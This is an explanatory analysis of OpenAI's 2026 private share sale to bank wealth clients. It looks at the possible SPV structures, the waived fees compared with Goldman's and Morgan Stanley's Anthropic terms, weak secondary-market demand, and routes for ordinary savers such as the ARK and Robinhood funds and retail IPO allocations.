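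OpenAI wrote in March that it had "extended participation to investors through bank channels", which could describe either arrangement. A third possibility is that the three banks hold the shares on their clients' behalf, in which case the clients would not appear on the cap table, but no SPV would be involved. Brokers usually hold listed shares this way, and each broker counts as one holder of record, as Cohen & Gresser explain.

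A company or SPV that sells securities under Regulation D is supposed to file a notice called *Form D* with the SEC within 15 days of the first sale. The form lists the exemption the seller used, the minimum investment, the amount sold and the number of investors so far. If one of the banks ran an SPV for OpenAI shares, its Form D would fill several gaps in what is known about the sale.

No published account links any of the three banks to such a filing. IPO Monitor's *OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), a page on an automated tracking site, lists ten Form D filings by OpenAI-related SPVs between 12 March and 21 May. It identifies the SPVs only by number, but two of the numbers match vehicles that appear by name elsewhere:

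- Kaleida Capital OpenAI SPV I filed on 25 March and used the 100-owner exemption, according to Pipeline Road's *Kaleida Capital OpenAI SPV I Files Under Investment Company Act Section 3(c)(1)* (2026).
- ELSA Capital OpenAI SPV I filed on 14 April and used the exemption for qualified purchasers, according to Pipeline Road's *ELSA Capital OpenAI SPV I Files Under Section 3(c)(7)* (2026).

Both belong to a larger entity called CGF2021 LLC, and neither article mentions a bank. That leaves eight filings without a name. Four of them were made between OpenAI's February announcement and 15 April, the filing deadline for an SPV that made its first sale on the day the round closed. One of the four could belong to a bank, although IPO Monitor classes all ten filings as secondary-market deals. If that is right, the money did not go to OpenAI.

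A bank's SPV might also be missing from the list because its name need not include "OpenAI", which would make it harder for a tracker to find. Some sellers also rely directly on the Securities Act's general exemption for private sales, which does not require a Form D. The lack of a known filing is only slight evidence against SPVs. The clients probably did hold their shares through SPVs. The main evidence is that two of the banks had just used SPVs for Anthropic.

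The bank clients probably got Series C preferred stock, either directly or through an SPV, but no published source confirms this. Amazon agreed to buy Series C preferred in February. On 31 March the fund manager ARK Invest bought about $240 million of OpenAI equity for three of its funds, and Parameter lists the holding as "OpenAI Group PBC, Series C". So OpenAI sold Series C to at least one investor that was much smaller than Amazon and, like the bank clients, came in at the end of the round.

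### OpenAI's consent

Many people were already selling access to OpenAI through SPVs, and OpenAI had warned the public about them. All of its equity carries transfer restrictions, OpenAI (2025) explained in a notice on 16 July 2025. Nobody can transfer it, "directly or indirectly", without the company's written consent, and OpenAI treats any attempt to do so as void. The warning covered four kinds of offer:

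- direct sales of OpenAI equity;
- investments in SPVs that own it;
- digital tokens that represent the equity or a stake in an SPV;
- forward contracts, in which a seller promises to hand over shares later, and similar deals.

A buyer might lose money if the company hasn't approved the sale. Suppose a Harrow Ovens employee agrees to sell $100,000 of shares to an SPV without asking the company, and the SPV's manager sells parts of the SPV to ten people. Harrow finds out and refuses to recognise the sale. It still treats the employee as the shareholder, and the SPV owns no shares. The ten buyers can try to get their money back from the manager or the employee, but they have no claim on Harrow, even if its shares have tripled in value. OpenAI told buyers that an interest acquired this way would "carry no economic value to you".

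OpenAI has an interest in making these offers sound dangerous, because it doesn't receive the money that goes to unauthorised SPVs, and strict control over transfers lets it choose its shareholders. A court might also treat some buyers more kindly than OpenAI would. The notice conceded that not every offer was a problem, since some sellers do have consent, but an outsider usually can't check whether they do. In March 2026, while OpenAI's round was still open, Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Blockbuster IPO Lures Investors Into Murky Private Deals* (2026) reported that rich people were asking wealth managers and friends for access to SPVs with SpaceX or OpenAI shares, and that some were handing over money while legal questions about the deals were unresolved.

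The bank sale avoided the main danger in these offers. OpenAI was issuing new shares, so the buyers did not depend on an employee or early investor having permission to sell. OpenAI also announced the sale and included the money in its total for the round. If the banks used SPVs, OpenAI almost certainly knew and agreed, and it would have little basis for claiming later that the clients' investments were void.

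That agreement would not automatically extend to later sales. The July notice covers both direct and indirect transfers, so a client who bought a $2 million stake through a bank's SPV and then sold half of it to a cousin would probably need OpenAI's consent. Without it, the cousin could be in the same position as the ten people who thought they had bought into Harrow.

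## What do the waived fees and the tripled target show about demand?

Friar told CNBC that OpenAI had seen "really strong demand" from individuals, and the sale reached three times its target, which seems to support her claim. But the bank clients bought on unusually cheap terms. In the same weeks, several professional investors tried to sell OpenAI shares and found no buyers.

### What clients paid in fees

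The bank clients apparently paid nothing beyond the price of the shares. Most of the evidence comes from a Bloomberg article, *OpenAI Is Falling Out of Favor With Secondary Buyers* (Parmar, 2026), published on 1 April, the day after the round closed. An OpenAI spokesperson said by email that the company had opened its bank channel "with zero fees to counter the high fee broker model". A person familiar with the matter said that banks including Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were offering the shares to wealth clients without carry, a share of the profits. The banks declined to comment.

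OpenAI's claim is broader than the anonymous source's. A sale without carry could still involve a placement fee or a yearly management fee, and Parmar does not report that the source ruled those out. Oninvest's *Investors lost interest in OpenAI shares on the secondary market*, a summary of the Bloomberg article, describes the banks as selling "without charging a commission", but this is a looser wording of what the same source said, so it adds no support for OpenAI's claim. Bloomberg's account of the waiver doesn't mention JPMorgan. The only evidence that clients of all three banks paid no fees of any kind is therefore OpenAI's own statement.

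Parmar wrote that the banks "have begun offering" the shares, although OpenAI had just announced that the round was complete. The article was probably describing the sale that had just ended, since OpenAI's total for individuals was still a little over $3 billion a week later.

The banks may have earned money from the sale even if their clients paid no fees. A company can pay a placement agent out of the money raised, in which case all the shareholders bear the cost. OpenAI has not disclosed any such payment.

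### What two of the banks charged for Anthropic

Goldman and Morgan Stanley had offered their clients a stake in Anthropic, the maker of Claude and OpenAI's closest competitor, in February. Both banks proposed to charge for it. Unnamed people gave the terms to the Financial Times, and Private Banker International summarised them:

- Goldman proposed a management fee of 1.25% and carry of 17.5%, with the carry due only if returns reached at least 8%. It did not propose a placement fee.
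- Morgan Stanley proposed a placement fee of 1%, with no management fee and no carry.

FStech's *Banks charged ‘sharply different’ fees to customers for Anthropic investment access*, a second summary of the same story, calls Morgan Stanley's 1% a management fee, which is normally charged every year. The first version is more likely to be right because it fits a Morgan Stanley spokesperson's statement that the bank could "frequently offer access without management or carry fees".

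Suppose a client invests $1 million, holds the investment for two years and sells it for $1.5 million. On Goldman's Anthropic terms, the client would pay a management fee of $12,500 a year, or $25,000 over the two years. The client would also pay 17.5% of the remaining $475,000 profit, or $83,125, bringing the total to about $108,000. Morgan Stanley would charge $10,000 at the start. On the terms OpenAI described, the client would keep the whole $500,000.

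The press accounts leave some details of Goldman's terms open, so the $108,000 depends on three assumptions:

- Goldman charges the management fee every year on the original $1 million, and the client pays it on top of the investment.
- The 8% condition refers to the return per year. A gain of 50% in two years passes it easily.
- Once the investment passes 8%, carry applies to all the profit left after management fees. If it applied only to profit above 8% a year, the carry would be about $54,000 and the total about $79,000.

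If FStech is right about the 1%, Morgan Stanley's charge would double to $20,000.

The next table repeats the calculation for other sale prices, on the same assumptions.

| Sale price of a $1 million stake after two years | Goldman's Anthropic terms | Morgan Stanley's Anthropic terms | OpenAI's stated terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| $1 million | $25,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
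| $1.5 million | about $108,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| $3 million | about $371,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

A bank that waives carry gives up a lot if the shares triple and nothing if they stay flat. A 1% placement fee on the full $3 billion would have come to $30 million. Goldman's Anthropic terms would have brought in $37.5 million a year plus carry, or about $324 million in total if the shares rose by half in two years.

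### Why were there no fees?

OpenAI's explanation fits its earlier conduct. It had been warning the public about unauthorised sellers since July 2025, and an approved channel without fees would draw buyers away from them. But pointing out that brokers charge high fees was also a convenient reply to bad publicity. Bloomberg first published an article quoting brokers on how little their customers wanted OpenAI shares, and later added the spokesperson's comment.

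A more sceptical explanation is that banks waive fees on shares that are hard to sell. Parmar does not say this outright, but the article mentions the waiver alongside the usual carry, often 15% to 20% of profits, that Goldman was still charging clients who wanted Anthropic. This suggests that Goldman waived its fee on OpenAI shares because clients were less eager to buy them.

That comparison works only for Goldman. Morgan Stanley had not asked for carry on Anthropic either, so the lack of carry on OpenAI doesn't indicate how the bank rated demand. At most, it gave up a 1% placement fee. Goldman does seem to have departed from its usual practice, since its spokesperson told the Financial Times that the bank used "a consistent, traditional fee structure" when it sold stakes in single companies. But Goldman's fees on Anthropic may have been the exception. People familiar with such deals said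 that a management fee is uncommon for a vehicle that holds one company, and that banks more often charge a modest placement fee and a small sum for upkeep.

Goldman and Morgan Stanley chose very different fees for Anthropic, yet neither took carry on OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's source. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI asked for the waiver, as its spokesperson's "we did this" implies. If each bank had waived carry because of weak interest among its own clients, the two would have been less likely to choose the same terms.

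OpenAI's motive for insisting on zero fees is still unclear. It may have wanted to undercut brokers, or it may have worried that private clients wouldn't accept an $852 billion valuation. The size of the sale doesn't show which, because clients presumably knew the fees were waived when they placed their orders. An earlier offer with fees would be much better evidence, but nobody has reported one.

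The banks had reasons to accept even if the shares were easy to sell. Access to private companies is becoming the main way for private banks to compete for clients, according to Global Finance's *Private Markets Are the New Must-Haves*. It cites a survey in which the average ultra-rich investor held 20% of their portfolio in private equity, twice the level of two years earlier. A bank might well forgo a 1% fee to keep a client with $70 million in their account. OpenAI was also a valuable customer. Morgan Stanley was one of OpenAI's first clients and had since won a lot of business from the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley’s OpenAI Ties Show How Bank Reels in Hot Startups* (2025).

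### What does three times the target measure?

The amount sold is the only public measure of how much the banks' clients wanted the shares. OpenAI had probably fixed the price with its anchor investors in February, so strong demand could increase the size of the sale but not the price.

The sale raised three times its target, but that multiple depends on how low OpenAI set the target as well as on how much investors bought. If OpenAI had aimed for $3 billion, the same orders would only have met the target. $1 billion was a modest aim for three of the largest wealth managers in the world. A thousand clients investing $1 million each would have met it, and $1 million is less than 1.5% of the average account at Goldman's wealth business. Friar told CNBC that OpenAI was "testing the waters" with individuals, and a company trying something for the first time has good reason to choose a target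 it expects to reach.

OpenAI's August 2025 fundraising is an example of what seems to be very strong demand. The company raised $8.3 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, and the New York Times reported that the offer was five times oversubscribed, according to Fortune (2025). Investors had apparently asked for about $40 billion of shares. Many of OpenAI's early backers were reportedly frustrated because the company cut their allocations to make room for new investors.

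"Five times oversubscribed" and "three times the target" measure different things. Oversubscription compares what investors ordered with what was on offer, while Friar compared what OpenAI sold with what it had planned to sell. If clients ordered $6 billion and OpenAI accepted half, demand was twice the amount sold. If OpenAI accepted every order, the clients of three banks wanted only $3 billion at that price, even without fees. In 2011, Goldman's clients alone asked for more than $3 billion of Facebook shares, with a 4% placement fee. Friar has not disclosed the total orders for OpenAI, which would be a better measure of demand than the target.

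Wealthy individuals were willing to invest at least $3 billion in OpenAI at the round's valuation, provided they could do so through their own banks and, apparently, without paying a fee. That was three times what OpenAI had planned to raise from them.

### The shares nobody wanted in April

OpenAI's share price on the secondary market was falling in the spring of 2026. Ken Smythe, the founder of the broker Next Round Capital, told Bloomberg that about half a dozen institutional investors, including hedge funds and venture capital firms with large stakes, had recently asked his firm to sell roughly $600 million of OpenAI shares. Smythe could not find a buyer among the hundreds of institutions his firm deals with, although buyers had told him they had $2 billion ready to invest in Anthropic.

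Parmar also reports that Next Round was receiving bids for OpenAI at a valuation of about $765 billion, 10% below the round's valuation. This seems to contradict Smythe's remark that nobody would take the shares. Presumably the sellers wanted more than the bidders were offering, or the bids were too small for such large stakes. Either way, Smythe's remark does not show that the shares were unsellable at every price.

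The 10% discount may also be slightly misleading. If a bidder excluded the shares that the anchor investors had not yet paid for, the round's price implied a valuation of $777 billion, and a bid at $765 billion was less than 2% lower. Parmar compares the bids with the full valuation, which suggests that Next Round did too, but private share prices are too imprecise for us to be certain.

The $600 million of shares that sellers asked Next Round to place was only about 0.07% of OpenAI and a fifth of what the bank clients had just bought, but it was almost a quarter of the roughly $2.5 billion in transactions the firm had handled in total. Still, the firm's size can't be the main explanation for the weak demand it saw, because its customers had more than three times as much money waiting for Anthropic. Other brokers saw the same preference. Augment and Hiive both reported record demand for Anthropic,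 and Augment, like Next Round, was seeing bids that valued the company at roughly $600 billion, more than 50% above its February round.

Smythe gave a milder account in a television interview, transcribed on Dailymotion, in which the main change was in supply. He said that a year earlier his firm could not hold on to an OpenAI share for more than a day. Since then, he said, OpenAI had issued so much stock that even the largest investors could not absorb what was for sale, although "the demand is still there".

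Smythe's opinion of the funding round deserves less weight than his account of his own business. He argued that the $122 billion was "not a real $122 billion", partly because SoftBank's later payments depended on milestones, but those payments had fixed dates, as Axios reported. He also counted Robinhood-type platforms and ARK's funds among the sources of the $3 billion, which OpenAI and Friar attributed to bank clients. Neither point casts much doubt on what he saw in his own business.

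By April 2026, existing OpenAI shares were cheaper than new ones, a reversal from the previous summer. In August 2025, investors were prepared to buy existing shares at a valuation of $500 billion while the company was still raising a $40 billion round at $300 billion. Axios' *Why some OpenAI investors are buying shares at a much higher price* (2025) attributes this to "allocation issues". SoftBank was due to supply $30 billion of the round, which left only $10 billion for everyone else, and investors who could not get enough new shares paid two-thirds more for existing ones.

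Investors had several reasons to hesitate. Adam Crawley, a co-founder of Augment, thought that Anthropic offered a better balance of risk and reward because its valuation might catch up with OpenAI's, while it was "less clear" how an OpenAI buyer would make money soon. Smythe pointed to OpenAI's heavier losses. Later that month, Rolfes (2026) wrote in a note for the research firm PitchBook, *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait*, that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets and had promised more than $1.15 trillion for computing infrastructure. Rolfes thought that a listing was now realistic only in mid- to late 2027, which would leave buyers waiting longer to sell.

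### How could both be true?

In short, wealthy individuals bought more than $3 billion of OpenAI shares at a price that Smythe's institutions were refusing to pay.

Part of the explanation is that the institutions and the bank clients were different buyers. Many institutions already owned OpenAI shares, and a fund that has as much of one company as it wants will turn down more even if it thinks well of the business. Most of the bank clients were probably buying OpenAI shares for the first time. The institutions in Smythe's pool could also try to buy Anthropic shares instead. Some bank clients had been offered Anthropic shares in February, but that round was over by late March.

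Twenty-five institutions other than the anchors also bought in the round, so amateurs were not the only investors willing to pay the price. But Parmar points out that existing investors often take part in a new round because the founders may dislike a refusal, and then sell some of their exposure on the secondary market. An investor can therefore help fill a round and add to the shares for sale a few weeks later. Private clients had no relationship with OpenAI's founders to protect, so in that respect their $3 billion is better evidence of real interest than the institutions' money.

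OpenAI's control over transfers also kept the two groups apart. A client who saw the lower price could not safely buy through a broker instead, because OpenAI might not recognise the sale, so it made sense to pay more for shares from the company itself. But the need for consent can't explain why OpenAI's shares were cheaper through brokers. Anthropic also forbids transfers without permission, yet buyers were offering prices far above its last valuation.

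Fees could also cancel out much of the discount. A bank client might invest $1 million at the round's price and pay no fees. At a valuation of $765 billion, the same stake would cost about $898,000 through a broker, a saving of $102,000, but the broker's vehicle might take 20% of any profit, known as carry, and charge nothing else. If the stake later sells for $1.5 million, the profit is $602,000 and the carry is about $120,000, which leaves the broker's buyer about $18,000 worse off than the bank client. If it sells for only $1 million, the carry is about $20,000 and the broker's buyer is about $82,000 better off. An individual who expected OpenAI to grow quickly could therefore reasonably prefer the bank's offer, while one who expected the price to stay flat should have wanted the discount.

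The bank sale may even have weakened the secondary market. Some of the people who bought through JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley or Goldman might otherwise have gone to a broker, and OpenAI said it wanted to take customers from brokers. The effect on Next Round was probably small, because Smythe was looking for institutional buyers.

The two pieces of evidence are compatible. The bank sale is a much better guide to whether rich individuals wanted OpenAI shares. The secondary market is more informative about whether informed buyers would accept the $852 billion valuation when they were free to offer less, and in April the customers of at least one broker would not.

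### Did demand recover?

Interest in OpenAI picked up over the summer. In July, Business Insider's *OpenAI has seen a 'resurgence' of interest in secondary markets* used data from the trading platform Caplight to put the company's valuation at $933 billion, up 20% over three months. That implies a valuation of about $780 billion in April, which is close to the bids Next Round had reported and makes them more believable. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*, gave a slightly lower valuation, $908 billion on 10 July. Secondary prices are estimates based on scattered deals, so a gap of that size is not surprising.

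Traders credited OpenAI's new models and its coding agent, Codex, for the change. Some also wanted OpenAI shares as a hedge now that Anthropic had become the more expensive company. But Anthropic still had five buyers for every two who wanted OpenAI, according to Glen Anderson, chief executive of the broker Rainmaker Securities.

In August OpenAI reportedly bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at the round's valuation of $852 billion. Eastmoney's *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性* (2026) reports that no outside investors took part. The buyback therefore doesn't test demand, since OpenAI was the only buyer and reused the price from its last round. It let staff cash out without finding outside buyers, and it cost OpenAI more than twice what the bank clients had invested.

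By September the gap in demand between OpenAI and Anthropic was still wide. Garfinkle (2026), in *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million*, reported for Fortune that a buyer could get into OpenAI with $500,000 to $1 million, while one investor thought it would be difficult to get into Anthropic with less than $25 million. Sellers with many eager buyers have little reason to deal with small ones, so the lower entry point suggests weaker demand for OpenAI. Caplight's chief executive, Javier Avalos, said that interest in OpenAI had "somewhat recovered" from its lows earlier in the year. Clara Vydyanath of Underline Capital called OpenAI "a phenomenal deal" at current prices, which implies that other buyers were not bidding the shares up.

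David McClure, whose firm Practical Venture Capital buys secondary shares, said the weakness before the recovery was worst in the early second quarter, just after the bank sale closed. The banks' clients had therefore bought when the shares were close to their least popular of the year. This makes their $3 billion a stronger sign of enthusiasm, though it may also show that they were paying less attention to the secondary market than professional buyers were.

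### Was it the banks' largest private placement ever?

As further evidence of demand, Friar told CNBC that the sale was the largest private placement the banks had ever done, Babu reports. The Reuters article paraphrases her, so it could have left out any qualification she added, such as "for individuals" or "in a private company".

The missing words matter because "private placement" covers bonds as well as shares, and sales to pension funds and insurers as well as to rich families. Large companies sometimes raise more than $3 billion at a time by selling bonds privately to institutions, and banks like these three arrange such deals, so the claim is doubtful if taken literally.

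Friar more likely meant the largest sale of a private company's shares to the banks' wealth clients. Few public figures are available for comparison. The three banks' combined total is well above the $1 billion of Facebook shares that Goldman sold, but if they split it evenly, Goldman's part would be only slightly larger than that. Goldman also offered its richest clients a stake in the payments company Stripe, according to an earlier Business Insider newsletter, which does not give the size of the offer. The strongest other candidate is Anthropic's February round, because Goldman and Morgan Stanley both received allocations in it and passed shares on to clients. The round raised $30 billion, but neither bank has published how much its clients bought.

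None of the three banks has publicly confirmed the record. Friar may well have been repeating what their staff told her, and the banks would know their own past sales. But bankers have good reason to describe a deal in flattering terms when the client is about to choose underwriters for a huge IPO, and the easiest record to cite is usually the one in the narrowest category.

Even on the narrow reading, a record in dollars partly reflects the size of the company. Facebook sold 2% of itself for $1 billion at a $50 billion valuation, while OpenAI sold about 0.35% for $3 billion at a valuation 17 times as high.

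## Could ordinary savers take part?

Ordinary savers almost certainly could not buy shares through the three banks, but they could buy funds that owned a little OpenAI stock. OpenAI has also promised to reserve part of its IPO for individuals.

### How rich were the buyers?

Morningstar calls the bank clients "wealthy", which describes them better than "retail". Morgan Stanley's clients for such deals typically have at least $20 million, and Goldman's average account is about $70 million. The median US household had a net worth of about $193,000 in 2022, including its home, according to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, so Goldman's average account is about 360 times that amount.

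Those figures describe the banks' usual clients. Neither OpenAI nor the banks published how wealthy the buyers were, and some may have been much poorer than the average client. JPMorgan is harder to judge because it serves millions of ordinary households and also runs a private bank for the very rich.

The buyers can't have been typical households. Nearly all of them had to be accredited investors. Even if there were about 6,000 buyers, the upper estimate, the average purchase was about $500,000, more than two and a half times the median household's net worth.

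Private banks' "access" programs can be limited to very wealthy people. In September 2025, for example, Bank of America and its brokerage arm Merrill launched an "Alts Expanded Access Program" for people with a net worth of at least $50 million, according to Global Finance.

### The ARK funds

On the day the round closed, OpenAI announced that ARK Invest, Cathie Wood's investment firm, would add OpenAI shares to several *exchange-traded funds* (ETFs). Shares in an ETF trade on a stock exchange, so anyone with a brokerage account can buy them.

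The three funds were the ARK Innovation ETF (ARKK), the ARK Fintech Innovation ETF (ARKF) and the ARK Next Generation Internet ETF (ARKW). Each planned to put about 3% of its assets into OpenAI, for a total of about $240 million, according to Coinlive's summary of a Bloomberg report. ARK already held OpenAI in a venture fund, but not in an ETF. Most of the $240 million probably came from ARKK. It had $6.68 billion of net assets at the end of January, according to ARK Invest's *Semi Annual Shareholder Report* (2026), and 3% of that is about $200 million.

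None of these accounts includes ARK's price per share, but we can estimate it. Particle.news' *ARK Invest Tilts Toward AI With CoreWeave Buy*, a brief news digest, reports that the three funds acquired 348,995 units of OpenAI's Series C stock. Dividing $240 million by that number gives about $688 per share. If the $240 million is correct to the nearest $10 million, the price was between $673 and $702. That is consistent with Amazon's filing, which implied a price above $552.02. At $688, the bank clients' $3 billion would have bought about 4.4 million shares.

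SEC rules bar an ETF from buying illiquid investments if that would leave more than 15% of its net assets in them. An investment is illiquid if the fund can't expect to sell it within seven days without significantly moving its price. OpenAI shares count as illiquid because a holder needs the company's consent to sell them.

The rule exists because investors can leave an ETF on any trading day. Large trading firms return ETF shares to the fund in exchange for cash or some of its holdings. The fund uses its liquid holdings to meet these withdrawals, so the illiquid ones become a larger share of what remains. Suppose a $6 billion fund owns $180 million of OpenAI stock, or 3%. If investors withdraw half the money, the OpenAI stake rises to 6% of the fund. Withdrawals would have to reach 80% before the stake reached 15%, assuming the fund had no other illiquid holdings and prices stayed the same.

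The small stake also limits the effect of a wrong valuation. OpenAI's shares have no daily market price, so ARK has to estimate their value. If ARK's estimate is 20% too high, a fund that reports having 3% of its assets in OpenAI overstates its total value by about 0.5%.

But a small stake can't help the fund's investors much either. After SpaceX's stock market debut in June, Morningstar's *ARK Innovation ETF ARKK* did not list OpenAI among the fund's ten largest holdings. Tesla was the largest, at about 10% of the fund, so a 30% rise in Tesla's shares would have helped investors about as much as a doubling of OpenAI's.

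### Robinhood's fund

Robinhood, a US brokerage app, runs a fund with a much larger share of its money in OpenAI. Robinhood Ventures Fund I bought about $75 million of OpenAI common stock on 17 April 2026 and announced the purchase five days later, Quartz (2026) reported. The fund has no minimum investment, wealth test or performance fee. Its expense ratio, or yearly running cost, is 3.13%, according to Axios' *You can buy OpenAI shares on Robinhood now*. ARKK's is 0.75%.

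The fund is a *closed-end fund*, so investors who want to leave must sell their shares to someone else on the stock exchange. The fund does not have to buy the shares back, so it never has to sell OpenAI stock quickly to pay departing investors. It can therefore hold mainly private companies. Its other investments include the data company Databricks and the finance app Revolut, according to Robinhood (2026).

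The disadvantage is that the fund's share price can move far from the value of its assets. In an ETF, the trading firms that exchange shares for holdings normally keep the two close, because they can profit from any gap. A closed-end fund has no such mechanism. Suppose a fund owns $25 of assets per share and its shares trade at $30, a *premium* of 20%. An investor who spends $1,000 gets only $833 of assets. If the premium later disappears, the investor loses $167 even though none of the companies has lost value. If the shares instead trade at $20, a *discount* of 20%, the same $1,000 buys $1,250 of assets.

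Robinhood's fund listed at $25 a share in March and, after what Morningstar called a bumpy debut, was trading only slightly above that price when the OpenAI round closed. Axios reported that the shares rose 12% in premarket trading on news of the OpenAI purchase. The fund's size at listing was $658.4 million, according to *Robinhood Ventures Fund I IPO and NYSE listing*, a page by Davis Polk, a law firm that worked on the deal. If it was still worth about that much, a 12% rise added about $79 million, slightly more than the fund had just spent on OpenAI.

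The fund exchanged cash for shares, which should not by itself have made it much more valuable. The assets would justify the whole rise only if Robinhood had bought its OpenAI stake for about half its true worth. More likely, traders were willing to pay a premium for a rare way to own OpenAI, although prices before the market opens come from few trades and the jump may not have lasted.

Robinhood did not publish the price it paid per share. It may have paid less than ARK, because it bought common stock instead of Series C preferred, and brokers were already seeing bids below the round's valuation.

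The deal also ended an awkward period between the two companies. In 2025 Robinhood said it had created digital tokens of OpenAI shares, and OpenAI responded that it had not approved any transfer of equity. Robinhood then explained that an SPV held the shares and the tokens were not technically equity. By April 2026 Robinhood was a business customer of OpenAI.

### How much OpenAI does $1,000 buy?

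An investor who put $1,000 into ARKK would own about $30 of OpenAI, based on the reported 3% weight. No weight is available for Robinhood's fund, but its $75 million OpenAI investment is about 11.4% of the fund's size at its listing. The table uses that estimate and shows the effect of paying a 12% premium.

| Way of investing $1,000 | OpenAI stock owned | Yearly charges | Investment needed to own $1,000 of OpenAI |
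|---|---|---|---|
| ARKK | $30 | $7.50 | about $33,300 |
| Robinhood's fund, at the value of its assets | about $114 | about $31 | about $8,800 |
| Robinhood's fund, at a 12% premium | about $102 | about $28 | about $9,800 |
| Bank sale | $1,000 | apparently none | $1,000 |

The banks presumably would not have accepted a $1,000 order, so the last row is there only to show how much less direct the public routes were. Someone who wanted only OpenAI would pay about 25 cents a year in fees for each dollar of it held through ARKK, and about 27 cents through Robinhood's fund. Most of that fee covers managing the fund's other investments, so it is less unreasonable for someone who also wants those.

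ARK's three ETFs and Robinhood's fund, the two public routes, together bought about $315 million of OpenAI stock, roughly a tenth of what the bank clients bought. Ordinary savers held only part of that, because wealthy people and institutions can buy these funds too.

### The promise of IPO shares

Friar told CNBC on 8 April that OpenAI would "for sure" reserve some IPO shares for individuals. In an IPO, the company and its banks decide who can buy at the offer price before trading begins, and individuals typically receive only 5% to 10% of the shares, according to Babu. Friar did not say what percentage OpenAI would reserve.

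Awesome Capital's *OpenAI plans retail IPO share allocation, CFO says* (2026), a repost of a news article, records several reasons Friar gave for the promise. She said that AI companies need to earn the public's trust, and that she did not want a small group to benefit while "everyone else gets left behind". She also pointed to her time as chief financial officer of the payments company Square, which offered shares in its IPO to the small businesses that used its products. She thought being a consumer brand helped too, saying "I hope everyone wants to own part of ChatGPT".

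The last reason is that ChatGPT's users already know OpenAI, so the company can find buyers among them without much persuasion. This is the most commercial of the reasons and probably the most useful for predicting what OpenAI will do. Other companies had reasoned the same way. Renaissance Capital's *Get your slice* (2025) reported that a growing number of companies going public were reserving shares for individuals, many of whom were also customers.

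### What did SpaceX and Anthropic give individuals?

SpaceX planned to reserve up to 30% of its June 2026 IPO for individuals. Shortly before the listing, an unnamed person put their share in the low 20% range, according to *SpaceX cuts retail IPO allocation to low 20% range, source says*, a repost of a CNBC report. Individuals ended up with about 20% of the $86.2 billion offering, or roughly $17 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Investors at US Brokers Got at Least One IPO Share* (2026). That is almost six times what OpenAI raised from the banks' clients.

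The $17 billion included money from private-bank clients, whom the person who spoke to CNBC counted as retail investors alongside people using online brokers. "Retail" can therefore include wealthy people in IPO statistics, as it does in OpenAI's sale, and the share that went to people of modest means was probably below 20%.

SpaceX did reach many small investors, however. Every eligible customer who asked for shares through Robinhood, Charles Schwab, Fidelity, SoFi or Morgan Stanley's E\*TRADE received some, Bloomberg reported. Most got only a fraction of what they had ordered, according to the Star-Telegram. The shares rose from the offer price of $135 to $160.75 on the first day, a gain of 19%, which Fortune (2026) notes is the average for US IPOs over several decades. A customer who got one share therefore made $25.75 on paper, but some brokers restrict customers who sell quickly from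 taking part in later IPOs.

Anthropic's IPO in November was also open to retail investors. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the company was considering a retail share of 15% to 20%. *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea) cites the final prospectus as putting the share at less than 20%. *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (Yicai, 2026) gives about 15%, without naming a source.

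Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including 147 million that the banks had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). Fifteen per cent of the full amount would be about $14 billion, or about $12 billion if the 15% didn't apply to the option shares. Either figure is at least four times OpenAI's $3 billion sale through banks.

Every Robinhood customer who wanted Anthropic shares received at least one, while more than half of the about 1,200 institutions that placed orders received none, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic“超级IPO* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. This favored small investors less than it suggests, because one share cost only $83 and a broker can give a great many people at least one share with very little stock.

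People who missed out on shares at the offer price could still buy them on the exchange, but at a higher price. Anthropic's first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. The shares ended the day about 17% above the offer price, which left IPO investors with a gain but anyone who bought at the opening price with a loss of about 13%.

Both companies gave individuals well over the usual 5% to 10%. If OpenAI follows them, a share of 15% to 20% seems a reasonable guess.

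### Should ordinary savers get earlier access?

Supporters of wider access argue that companies now do much of their growing before they list, so people who can invest only in listed companies miss that growth. David Frame, who runs JPMorgan's global private bank, told Global Finance that "much of the current innovation and growth" is taking place in private markets. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, thinks opening those markets to everyone could be the most important thing his company ever does. In MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*, Annabel Brodie-Smith of the Association of Investment Companies, a British trade body, recommends closed-end funds as a way to invest "before the crowds pile in".

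All three represent businesses that sell this kind of access, but OpenAI's own history supports their argument. Investors valued the company at $300 billion in August 2025 and, before counting the new investment, at about 2.4 times as much, $730 billion, in February 2026. Nobody could benefit from that increase by buying OpenAI shares on a stock exchange.

The same numbers support the objection that ordinary savers are being let in late. For a buyer at $852 billion to make the same gain, OpenAI's value would have to reach about $2.1 trillion before any further new money. Late buyers may still gain, though, since OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation by November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

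PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes told Business Insider of a more specific worry, that individuals are "less sensitive to price" than institutions, so banks can set a higher IPO price when they rely on individuals' orders. OpenAI's spring sale fits this argument, since rich individuals paid the full price while some professional investors would not. Anthropic's IPO fits it less well. Although the company priced its shares above the range it first announced, they traded far higher on the first day, so the individuals who received them did not obviously overpay.

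Others worry that buyers can find out too little. When Anthropic filed for its IPO, Senator Elizabeth Warren sent the company four pages of questions about the dangers of its technology, its ties to Amazon and the chipmaker Broadcom, and its valuation. She wrote that the risks needed "greater scrutiny" before they became part of the public markets. Anthropic had just published its accounts, so her concern applies more strongly to funds that bought OpenAI stock in the spring, whose investors had no S-1 to read.

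Private shares are also hard to sell. George Walper of the research firm CEG Insights sees a conflict even among the rich, who want more private investments but also want to protect what they have. Ordinary savers can sell their holdings in the ARK and Robinhood funds on any trading day, which largely solves the problem of selling for them. But the OpenAI shares inside the funds are still hard to sell, so ARK keeps its stake small, and investors in Robinhood's fund may have to sell at a discount.

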